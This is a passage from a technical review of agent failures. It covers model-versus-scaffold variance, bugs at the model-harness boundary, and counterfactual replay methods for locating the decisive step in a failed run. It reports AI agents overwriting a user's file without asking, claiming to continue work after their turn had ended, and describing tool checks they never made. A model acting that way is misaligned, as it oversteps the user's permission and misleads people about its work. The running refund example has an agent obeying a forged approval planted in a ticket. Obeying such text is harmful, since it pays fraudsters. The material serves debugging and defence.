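| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Removing Qwen makes the model look much more important, because most of the interaction came from Qwen's failures in two scaffolds. Removing Gemma as well leaves eight models whose averages are within 5 points of each other, and the model's share falls by more than half. This fits the position paper's claim that the scaffold matters more when models have similar ability, though neither the model nor the scaffold dominates here.

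The choice of scaffolds for the panel matters just as much. On LOCA-Bench, the scaffold's share is 67% with all four scaffolds and only 25% without Codex CLI. On Wang and colleagues' questions about patient histories, swapping the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as swapping the model when they counted all five models, and 1.45 times as much for the three models in their main results. Both figures are correct, so whether the model or the scaffold appears to matter more depends on which models are included.

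The kind of task can reverse the answer even when the panel stays the same. These shares come from Zhang and colleagues' published success rates for the same four models and four scaffolds:

| Benchmark | Work | Model | Scaffold | Pairing and remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Customer requests handled through fixed services | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 58% | 13% | 29% |
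| SWE-bench-45 | Hard programming tasks | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench | Tasks with very long histories | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The test rules explain part of the difference. On VitaBench, the researchers switched off the scaffolds' own tools, so every agent had to act through the same set of services and the scaffolds had fewer ways to differ. Scaffolds have more room to differ on LOCA-Bench, where how they store and shorten the history can determine whether the model still has the facts it needs. A support agent that looks up one order and replies is closer to the VitaBench case, while one that works through a month of correspondence is closer to LOCA-Bench.

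### Chance, connections and changes hidden in the average

Random variation between runs limits how precisely results can be attributed to the model or the scaffold. On Wang and colleagues' clinical data tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, repeated runs accounted for 40% of the variance and the model for 36%. *Harness-Bench* and the scaffold comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* each used one attempt per task, so small residuals in either may be noise. Liu and Han found that rerunning tasks changed about as many outcomes as swapping the scaffold did, which is a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

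More runs won't average out the effect of a bad connection to the test. The basic OpenClaw adapter's patches often failed to apply, which would have appeared in a decomposition as a large scaffold effect every time.

Finally, a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but not the same 60, the scaffold has no effect on average but a large effect on many individual tasks. These task-level differences matter more than the average when explaining a single failed ticket. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* looked for them in 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It found an 84% probability that they were larger between scaffolds than between models, but could not determine whether scaffolds or models differed more in overall performance.

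The same analysis estimated how well a ranking would hold up under other, similar conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete configurations scored between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks, and rankings of models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. The difference arises because a good pairing counts as a real advantage when comparing configurations but as a distortion when comparing models. If $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ the variance due to pairings and $n_s$ the number of scaffolds tested, then the reliability of a model ranking, with unlimited tasks, approaches

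$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2 / n_s}.$$

If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, however many tasks are tested, but it can reach 0.8 with four. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

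The software firm in the refund case will ship one configuration, so it can learn most by running many tickets through the configurations it might use. A provider that wants to claim its model resists forged approval notes has to show this in several scaffolds, and running more tickets in its own scaffold can't substitute for testing in others.

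## Bugs that arise only where model output meets scaffold code

An agent-reactive bug, a term from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), occurs only when the model produces a particular output and the scaffold handles that output badly. Qwen3.8-27B had this kind of failure in Goose, where it kept requesting missing tools.

Suppose the shop's model requests the lamp refund with the amount written as "$180.00", and the scaffold's parser keeps only the digits. The shop then pays $18,000. If the model had written "180", or the parser had rejected the text, the shop would not have overpaid.

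| Kind of failure | Same scaffold, different model output | Same output, scaffold that handles it properly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coding defect | Still fails | Works |
| Plain model error | Works | Still fails |
| Agent-reactive bug | Works | Works |

Some failures are plainly coding defects, such as a payment tool that sends every refund twice, and others are plainly model errors, such as a reply that misstates the shop's opening hours even though they are in the context.

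Symptoms are a poor guide to whether the model or the scaffold is at fault. In 2025, some Codex replies switched to another language mid-sentence, which looks like a model error. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from OpenAI's Codex team, traced the problem to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 was also a coding defect, and Anthropic says it got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

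The table's last column depends on a judgment about what a scaffold should handle. The $180 refund is an agent-reactive bug if every refund tool should check for staff approval, but a model error if the tool only has to pay what the model requests.

### How common they are

Chen and colleagues collected all 32,373 issues (public reports from users) filed up to April 2026 in four open-source projects, the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. Keyword filters left 18,161 bug reports, 11,288 of which involved a call to a model. The researchers kept the 3,037 with enough discussion to analyse and classified 255 of them, or 8.4%, as agent-reactive bugs.

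| Symptom | What the user sees | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | A fluent but wrong answer or change, with no warning | 108 |
| Crash | A session that ends or cannot continue | 71 |
| Displayed error | An error message in place of a reply, in a session that still works | 34 |
| Retry loop | The same action, or nearly the same, over and over | 33 |
| Hang | No visible progress | 9 |

The most common trigger was a model not following its instructions (67 issues), followed by unexpected values in a tool request (62) and replies in a format the scaffold could not parse (49). Of the 49 format conflicts, 39 came from LangChain and CrewAI, whose users combine one parser with many models. In the most discussed issue, a LangChain user used an older model, flan-t5-xl, which returned "Assistant, how can I help you today?" The parser required labelled lines for a thought and an action, and the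 program crashed.

The boundaries between this category and pure scaffold bugs or pure model errors are unclear. In 23 issues, the model did something valid. For example, Codex once hung because a command timed out and left a second process running, and the scaffold kept waiting for that process to close its output. Any program that ran the same command could have caused this, so it seems closer to an ordinary coding defect. In another 20 issues, the model made something up. One Codex user received a detailed account of checks in a browser's developer tools, but the scaffold had no record of the tool calls. This is closer to an ordinary model error, unless a scaffold should check the model's claims against the scaffold's log.

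### A summary that lost the edits

Codex issue 5957 shows how compaction can produce a silent error:

1. The agent edits several files in a Java project.
2. The scaffold compacts the long history.
3. The summary leaves out the edits.
4. The model, which now has only the summary to go on, writes a new plan as if it were just starting and waits for the user.

Nothing crashes, so the user has to compare the chat history with the files to notice that the agent has lost its place.

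Both the model and the scaffold contributed to this failure, although compaction is a scaffold function. Tibo explains that the Codex scaffold prompts the model to write the summary, then clears the context and starts again from that summary. The model left out the edits, and the scaffold deleted the only other record of them in the context. A better summary would have prevented the failure, as would code that adds a list of changed files to every summary. The model might also have recovered if it had checked the files before planning.

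The Codex team found in its own tests that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The team changed the scaffold to avoid summarizing earlier summaries and added a warning that advises users to keep conversations short.

### A sub-agent that took over its parent's job

Some agents can delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, which is another run of the model with its own context. In Codex issue 13491, the main agent starts a sub-agent with a setting that copies the main agent's history into the new context. The scaffold then appends a handoff message with instructions to treat the next user message as the sub-agent's task.

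The history copied to the sub-agent is full of plans to delegate work. The sub-agent's model follows those plans as if they were its own instructions, ignores the handoff message, and tries to start sub-agents too. If these also inherit the history, the same thing can happen at the next level.

Chen and colleagues count this as a model ignoring instructions, which is accurate but incomplete. The scaffold had put two conflicting sets of instructions into one context, with only a single message to indicate which applied. It had also given the sub-agent a tool for starting more sub-agents. Starting the sub-agent with an empty history would remove the conflict, and withholding the tool would stop the recursion even if the model still misread its role.

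### The same mistake with different symptoms

A model's mistake can look very different from one scaffold to another. These are the 62 issues in which a model requested a real tool but gave a value that the tool or scaffold could not handle:

| Project | Crash | Retry loop | Displayed error | Silent error or hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-CLI | 7 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
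| Codex | 0 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

LangChain often lets a tool's error propagate until it ends the session, while Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again. In one issue, the model tried to replace a passage that did not exactly match anything in the file. When the edit failed, the model reread the file and tried the same kind of edit, repeating this until the agent reached its limit or the user stopped it.

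CrewAI often shows users the raw error. In one case, a model asked a "coworker" agent a question but left out the coworker's name. The scaffold set the name to an empty value, and the user saw an error about a 'NoneType' object, which doesn't help people who don't program in Python.

A team that starts returning tool errors to the model may therefore see loops instead of crashes, even though the model makes the mistake just as often, so the crash count alone doesn't show whether the model has improved.

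Sometimes the failure occurs even though the model's output is correct. In Gemini CLI, a model wrote a commit message (a short note describing a code change) that contained backticks. The scaffold passed the message through the command line, which treats text between backticks as a command, and the words inside them disappeared. The obvious fix is for the scaffold to pass the text without letting the command line interpret it, although retraining the model to avoid backticks would also prevent this failure.

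### The dispute over repairs

Users favoured changing the scaffold in 168 of the 255 issues (66%). They submitted code in 114 of these, and in the other 54 they complained about the scaffold, sometimes along with the model. Developers accepted a scaffold change in 62 issues (24%) and blamed the model in 39 (15%). They responded in another 116 (46%) without deciding where the fix belonged, and did not respond in the remaining 38.

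The answer depended heavily on what the model had done:

| Trigger | Issues | Silent errors | Scaffold change accepted | Developer blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 67 | 54 | 11 | 22 |
| Unexpected tool values | 62 | 9 | 22 | 5 |
| Wrong reply format | 49 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Valid action, poor handling | 23 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Invented facts or actions | 20 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
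| Empty reply | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Context too long | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Nonexistent tool or argument name | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Code can check whether a tool exists or a file path is missing, and many accepted changes add such checks. Others make the parser more tolerant, such as a LangChain change that lets a yes-or-no parser accept "Not relevant (NO)". Ignored instructions are much harder to detect in code because the reply is usually fluent and in the right format. This is probably a good part of why developers blamed the model more often when it ignored an instruction.

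In one of the disputed issues, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested recording each file's version and checking it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In another issue, the agent said it was continuing to work, but its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and the developer thought little could be done except to train the model better.

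Some failures can be addressed in both the model and the scaffold. Tibo describes Codex deleting and re-creating a file after failing to edit it, which can lose the file if something interrupts the agent in between. OpenAI planned to train the behaviour out of future models and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits in the scaffold. It could do both because it makes both the model and the scaffold, whereas developers of toolkits such as CrewAI can't retrain the models their users choose.

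Open disagreement was rarer than the totals suggest. Users wanted a scaffold change while developers blamed the model in only 19 issues (7%). The 66% also overstates how firmly users believe the scaffold is at fault, because users can submit changes to an open-source scaffold but not to the model. And Chen and colleagues included LangChain and CrewAI issues (83 of the 255) only if they had a linked code change, which makes proposals to change the scaffold more common in the sample.

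The developers' figures have a similar weakness. The researchers counted any accepted code change as a scaffold fix, even if the developer who accepted it blamed the model.

### What public issue trackers leave out

Users don't report silent errors they never notice, so silent errors are probably more common in practice than 108 in 255. Users who think the model isn't good enough may not report that either, at least not to the scaffold's maintainers. The 8.4% is a share of well-discussed reports, so the share among all agent failures could be quite different.

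Other surveys of issue trackers classify bugs differently. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,864 closed bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and attributed 10% to the AI's behaviour and 1% to compaction errors. But it generally does not count a model's inaccuracy as a bug unless the tool fails consistently, so the 10% is not an estimate of how often the model is at fault.

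Requiring a confirmed repair or a reproducible failure also removes some of the hardest cases. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sampled 385 faults from closed issues and accepted code changes, after filtering out reports that nobody could reproduce. An agent-reactive bug may need a long history and one unlikely reply from the model, which makes it hard to reproduce. Mismatched data formats were still the largest group of root causes, at 28%, and Shah and colleagues interpret them as a conflict between variable model output and the fixed rules of ordinary software.

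*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) studies 409 bugs from five toolkits, all with confirmed fixes. The code that connects to models and parses their replies had the largest share of the bugs, 25%, but only 47% of the fixes there came with a test. Developers could write more of these tests by feeding the scaffold a saved copy of the reply that caused the failure, so the model wouldn't have to repeat its mistake.

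### Intentions that never became actions

Researchers can avoid the biases of issue trackers by running the agents themselves and checking every attempt for one specific fault. Zhang and colleagues did this in *When Agents Fail*, after the model Kimi K2.7 scored very unevenly on ClawMark, a set of 100 office tasks that each span several simulated working days. The model attempted every task four times in each scaffold.

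| Scaffold | Average score (out of 100) | Runs that finished normally | Attempts with a lost action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.36 | 88% | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.65 | 53.25% | 0% |
| Codex CLI | 11.96 | 100% | 6.75% |
| Pi CLI | 11.93 | 99.25% | 40.5% |

A "lost action" here means the model's reasoning included an intention to act, but the response contained no tool request or visible text. The scaffold accepted the response anyway. An agent can therefore finish normally without doing anything it planned to do.

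Lost actions account for very little of the difference in Kimi's scores between scaffolds, even though they occurred only in the two scaffolds where it did badly. Within each of those two, attempts with a lost action scored less than 1.3 points below attempts without one. Even if lost actions caused that whole gap, they would have lowered Pi CLI's average by only about half a point ($0.405 \times 1.3 \approx 0.5$), while Pi CLI trailed OpenCode by 58 points.

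The strict definition may have missed related faults. If the model wrote "I'll check the calendar now" as visible text but never requested the calendar tool, the audit would not have counted it. Most of these runs also appear to have stopped long before the work was done, because Kimi used only about 56,000 tokens per attempt in Pi CLI and 173,000 in Codex CLI, compared with 3.2 million in OpenCode.

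Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Taking the best of four attempts at each task raised the average score by less than 0.3 points in Pi CLI and Codex CLI, compared with 11 points in OpenCode. The two scaffolds can generally handle these tasks, since the other two models tested there scored between 52 and 63 with them. On LOCA-Bench, the test with very long histories, Kimi did better in Codex CLI than in any other scaffold. The cause therefore probably involves something about ClawMark as well as the pairing of model and scaffold, but the audit did not find it.

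## Finding the step that decided a failed run

The ClawMark audit checked every run for one known fault. When nobody knows what the fault is, a team can look for the decisive step instead, which is the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failed run into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write the definition as

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde{\tau}_t) = 1\,\}.$$

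$\tilde{\tau}_t$ is the run produced by keeping everything before step $t$, replacing the model's action at step $t$ with a correct one, and letting the agent continue from there. $Z$ is 1 if this run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Suppose that in the refund case the agent wrote down a plan before acting:

| Step | What the agent did | Would a correct action here have prevented the payment? |
|---|---|---|
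| 1 | Looked up the order | The lookup was already correct |
| 2 | Accepted the forged approval and planned a refund | Yes |
| 3 | Called the refund tool for $180 | Yes |
| 4 | Confirmed the refund and closed the ticket | No, the money had gone |

Step 2 was decisive. The shop lost its money at step 3 and may not notice until someone checks the accounts, but by step 3 the agent was only carrying out its plan.

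The formula alone doesn't require the original action to be a mistake. Asking a member of staff about the exception instead of looking up the order would also have prevented the payment, so a literal reading gives step 1 as the deciding step. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore had annotators look for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, which requires someone to judge what counts as a mistake.

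The decisive step is also different from the component at fault. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent must route a $45,000 invoice. An outdated line in its instruction file prescribes the standard route for invoices under $50,000, but company policy sets the limit at $25,000, so the invoice should go to the procurement department. The decisive step is the model's choice of route, but the scaffold supplied the file with the outdated line. The model also ignores a flag marking the invoice for procurement review, so a more careful model might have avoided the error despite the outdated line.

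Jin and colleagues look for the decisive step only among the model's actions, so the step they identify is always something the model did, even if the scaffold mishandled a reasonable request. For example, if a parser turns "$180.00" into a payment of $18,000, the decisive step under their rule is the model's request, because writing "180" would have avoided the overpayment.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

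The easiest way to look for the decisive step is to give a language model the transcript and ask it which step it was. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs in which people labelled the decisive step by reading the logs and then discussing their disagreements. According to *CausalFlow*, the best method at the time found the right step in 14.2% of runs.

Newer models do better, but they still have trouble with long runs. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues gave several models only the failed trajectory, without the correct answer, and counted how often they named exactly the right step:

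| Source of the failed runs | Average steps | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built agents | 9 | 28.6% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 29 | 41.5% | 45.3% | 52.5% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | 52 | 13.8% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 120 | 10.5% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Failed runs usually contain many mistakes that didn't cause the failure. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, or nearly eight per run, and only one error in each run was decisive. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. A reader who stops at the first mistake will therefore often miss the decisive one.

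Some of the low scores also come from doubtful labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Scores also depend on the prompt, so results from papers with different prompts are hard to compare. With GPT-4o, numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance raised accuracy on the hand-built agents from 6% to 24%.

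Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, avoid disputed labels by planting the errors themselves. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, make the agent commit one error there, and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. According to the dataset card, each label gives the agent that made the error, the step where it happened, and which of 17 kinds of error it was.

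*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models on the 311 runs in this benchmark that came from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1 found the planted error in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Each run has 30 steps, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though, because the wording of the faulty step can reveal them. Xu and Gao also trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it can't check a claim against anything earlier in the run. It found the error in all 311 runs. Using only the agent's written reasoning, it also found the error in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another agent.

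In ALFAgent's runs, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error, which is another clue to the error's location. The three language models did not appear to rely on this clue, but smaller models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels did. The smaller models scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

On AFTraj, a benchmark with both planted and natural failures, the word classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The natural failures mostly came from different kinds of task than the planted ones, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the shop would want to see a method work on natural failures before relying on it for its own tickets.

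### Running the refund again from a chosen step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests steps by executing them again, a form of counterfactual replay in which a team restores a run at a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. In Shah's example, which is close to the lamp case, a support agent pays a refund because a customer's message contains planted instructions.

The method has five interventions:

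| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model answers again from the same context | The model writes a new plan from the same ticket and order record |
| Force an action | A chosen action replaces the model's | The agent asks staff about the exception |
| Replace an observation | The tool returns a different result | The order record states that no exception exists |
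| Edit the context | The history changes | The forged paragraph disappears |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from this step onward | The new model writes the plan and finishes the ticket |

The model's output varies, so Shah runs each intervention many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. For example, if 12 of 20 continuations pay the forger, the share is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%.

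Resampling shows whether the same model might have acted differently at a given step, but the results need careful reading. Suppose the model accepts the forged approval in 40% of attempts and always pays once it has planned a refund. Resampling each step would then give these results:

| Step resampled | Continuations that pay the forger |
|---|---|
| 1. Order lookup | 40% |
| 2. Refund plan | 40% |
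| 3. Refund call | 100% |
| 4. Confirmation | 100% |

The lookup in step 1 was harmless, but it appears to matter as much as the plan because resampling it also resamples every later step, including the plan. The new plan is what prevents the payment.

Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, here step 2. The definition of the decisive step picks the earliest step instead, because it substitutes an action known to be correct. Resampling only gives the same model another try. Resampling any step before the real decision also reruns that decision, so every earlier step is credited with the effect of rerunning it.

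The number of continuations can affect which step the rule picks. If the model backed out of the refund at step 3 in 10% of attempts, 20 continuations would probably be too few to detect this, and the rule would still pick step 2. With 200 continuations, the effect would be clear and the rule would pick step 3, even though the plan mattered much more. Looking at the effects of all the steps is safer than looking only at the step the rule picks.

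Resampling also can't identify the deciding step if the model makes the payment every time, because every step would show 100% bad outcomes. The team would then have to edit the context or swap the model to learn anything.

Shah validated the method only on small synthetic systems with known answers. In one, the method correctly identified the middle of three steps as the one that decided the outcome. The demonstrations with agents use simulated tools, and Shah leaves out real tools with side effects. Replaying a refund ticket against a live payment system, for example, would pay the customer again each time.

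### Two mistakes that cause a failure together

Testing one step at a time gives misleading totals when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the agent pays only if it accepts the forged approval and also skips a required check with staff. Shah built a synthetic version of this, and the published total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled.

Both steps went wrong in the original run. Keeping both gives a bad outcome every time, resampling only one gives a bad outcome 30% of the time, and resampling both gives a bad outcome 9% of the time ($0.3^2$). The two mistakes together therefore account for 91 percentage points. But resampling each step separately gives two reductions of 70 points, which add up to 140.

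The Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order of adding the steps, divides the 91 points equally:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455.$$

Shah estimated the values from random samples of the orders and got 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about zero for a third. The estimator works on this case, but a real agent is harder because each step changes what the model reads at the next one.

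### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* replaces a step with a language model's correction, whereas Shah resamples the step. In its tests, *CausalFlow* used three corrections for each step. Across four benchmarks, it found successful corrections for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

For the web research tasks, the researchers had a language model predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded instead of actually rerunning it. They checked 30 corrections by hand on each of the two web benchmarks and found a precision of 91% on one and 86% on the other.

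A more serious problem is that the model writing the corrections also received the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web questions, fell by 21 percentage points from 21.9%. A correction that contains the answer could fix a run at almost any step, so its success is weak evidence that the original step caused the failure.

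DoVer, the system that Ma and colleagues built, starts from a suspicion and then tests it. It works on teams of agents in which an orchestrator gives instructions to the others:

1. A language model divides the transcript into separate attempts, starting a new one whenever the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a language model proposes a faulty step and a reason.
3. DoVer edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point.
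4. The agents continue from there, with the earlier history intact.

If the new run succeeds, that supports the suspicion. If the agents follow the edited instruction faithfully and still fail, DoVer rejects it. Depending on the tasks, between 30% and 60% of suspicions were either supported or rejected, and the rest remained unresolved. DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, so it can't directly test whether another agent's model or tools were at fault.

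A team can also look for the deciding step without first suspecting a particular one. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures how promising a partly completed run still is by continuing it from that point, without a targeted correction.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

All replay methods depend on restoring the run accurately. If the order lookup times out in the replay but worked in the original, the agent may behave differently for a reason unrelated to the team's edit.

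Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment whose tools can fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and compared the copies with one another and with the original run as it continued.

| Comparison | States that differed, tools failing 5% of the time | States that differed, tools failing 20% of the time |
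|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the original run, after restoring the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots had left out the program's position in its random number sequence, which is generated from a starting value called the seed. The original run had already used part of the sequence, but the copies all started from the same wrong place in it, so they agreed with one another. A team that compared only the copies would have concluded that its replay was perfect.

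Saving the position with the snapshot fixed the problem. Replaying the recorded actions from the start with the same seed also reproduced the original state in all 24 cases.

The differences never changed the final grade, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A model might instead give up or guess after a failed lookup, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how often such differences change a model's behaviour.

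One proposal is that anyone who attributes a failure by replay should publish a replay certificate, which reports how often restored runs agree with a reference run when nobody has edited anything. The reference has to be the original run or a separately rebuilt one, since another restored copy may share the same fault. The certificate should also report how many restorations failed and show that the comparison can detect deliberately planted differences.

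What the certificate has to show depends on the claim:

- "This run would not have paid the forger without the forged paragraph" is about one particular run. The restored run has to match the original exactly, including random events such as timeouts.
- "Without the paragraph, the agent would pay 5% of the time instead of 40%" is about rates. Individual runs may differ, but repeated unedited continuations from the restored and original states must give results that agree within a margin set in advance.

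The first kind of certificate may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and the replies differed in all four pairs they could compare. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a tiny sample, but Shah warns that hosted models can vary even at temperature zero and recommends reporting how often replayed actions match. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of *Causal Agent Replay*, DoVer, *CausalFlow* and *Who&When Pro* reports a measured certificate.

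### From the step to the component

Once replay has narrowed the failure to a step, the team can look for the component by restoring the state just before it and changing one thing at a time. It can change what the model saw, which model answered, or how the scaffold executed the answer. For the refund plan at step 2, 100 continuations of each version might give these results:

| Change | Refund requests | Wrong payments | What the change tests |
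|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | How often the agent fails from here anyway |
| Label the forged paragraph as the customer's words | 6 | 6 | How the scaffold builds the context |
| Use another model from step 2 onward | 2 | 2 | The model |
| Add an approval check to the refund tool | 40 | 0 | How the scaffold executes requests |

The unchanged version avoids the payment in 60 of 100 continuations, so a single run that avoids it after a change would be no evidence that the change helped. To test the parser that turned "$180.00" into $18,000, the team would run the model's original request through a corrected parser. A correct payment would show that the parser was a cause.

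None of Shah's five interventions makes this last kind of change. Replacing the refund tool's result with an error message would come closest, but that would change only what the model reads next. To learn whether the payment would still have gone out, the team has to run the same request through different code.

A model swap has to start at or before the decisive step. If the new model takes over at step 3, it reads a finished refund plan and may carry it out, so the run is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted the forged approval. The new model also inherits a history the old one wrote. In Codex, part of that history is encrypted reasoning, which a model from another provider couldn't read.

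Edits to the context have a similar limit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that an error may already have changed the world by the time someone repairs the history. If the team removes the forged paragraph after the refund is paid, the model sees an ordinary ticket and a refund with no apparent reason. To measure the paragraph's full effect, the team has to restore the run to a point before the model read it.

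A run may also fail because the task is faulty, and changing the agent won't fix that. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, in which a language model investigates a failed programming run and then decides whether the agent or the task was at fault. The best version used GPT-5.2 Codex and let it execute code and run tests. Its agreement with human judgements was 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Executing code helped some models more than others, and weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

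## How retries and automatic continuation multiply an error

A decisive step happens once in a run, but the scaffold may then repeat the mistake or give the model more chances to make it. Engineers use "retry" loosely for four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What happens | In the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retry of a failed call | The scaffold sends the same request again without asking the model | The payment service times out, so the tool code resends the refund |
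| Error returned to the model | The scaffold adds the error to the context, and the model chooses the next action | The model reads "invalid amount" and writes a new request |
| Automatic continuation | The model stops, and the scaffold prompts it to go on | The model leaves the ticket open, so the scaffold sends "continue" |
| Restart with fresh context | The scaffold discards the conversation and begins the task again | A second run opens the ticket with no record of the first |

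If the tool code automatically resends a payment, swapping the model won't prevent the duplicate. In the other three cases the model makes a new decision, so both model and scaffold can contribute. Toolkits also differ in their defaults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance, while OpenAI's toolkit turns the error into a message for the model.

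### The chance of at least one harmful action

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt ends in a harmful action. If attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ are harmless is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $n = 50$, this is about 64%.

Attempts at the same ticket are rarely independent, because they share a context, a possible misunderstanding and an environment that earlier attempts may have changed. The formula that holds in general is

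$$P_n = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of harm on attempt $k$, given that all earlier attempts were harmless.

The result can be much lower or much higher than 64%. If the agent misunderstands 2% of tickets and always pays wrongly on those, but never on the others, the chance of a wrong payment on a ticket is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 50. If failed lookups instead make the model more likely to guess, so that $p_k$ is 2% for the first ten attempts and 10% for the next forty, the chance of at least one wrong payment is almost 99%.

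### Errors that stay in the context

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past errors cause new ones. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong.

The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones after a long, correct history, but even those with over 200 billion parameters did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents run on reasoning models, so the effect may be weaker for them, but the test involved adding numbers, which is much simpler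 than handling a ticket.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern. These estimates come from labeling finished transcripts, so they don't establish what caused the failures.

Recording a failed call in the context can make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible actions, the probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the scaffold had recorded the call and its error. About 83% of the effect came from the text of the call being in the context, regardless of the result, so a clearer error message would have done little.

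Deleting the failed attempt before retrying made exact repetition of the bad call 2.6 times as common. Deletion restored the context that had produced the call, and the same model tends to make the same choice in the same context. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

Larger models can have the opposite problem. Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in the tool result, where the right response was to repeat the request. Five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Removing the failed exchange also made Llama models stop when they should have continued. Keeping the exchange and adding a user turn about the error avoided this.

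### Errors that stay in the environment

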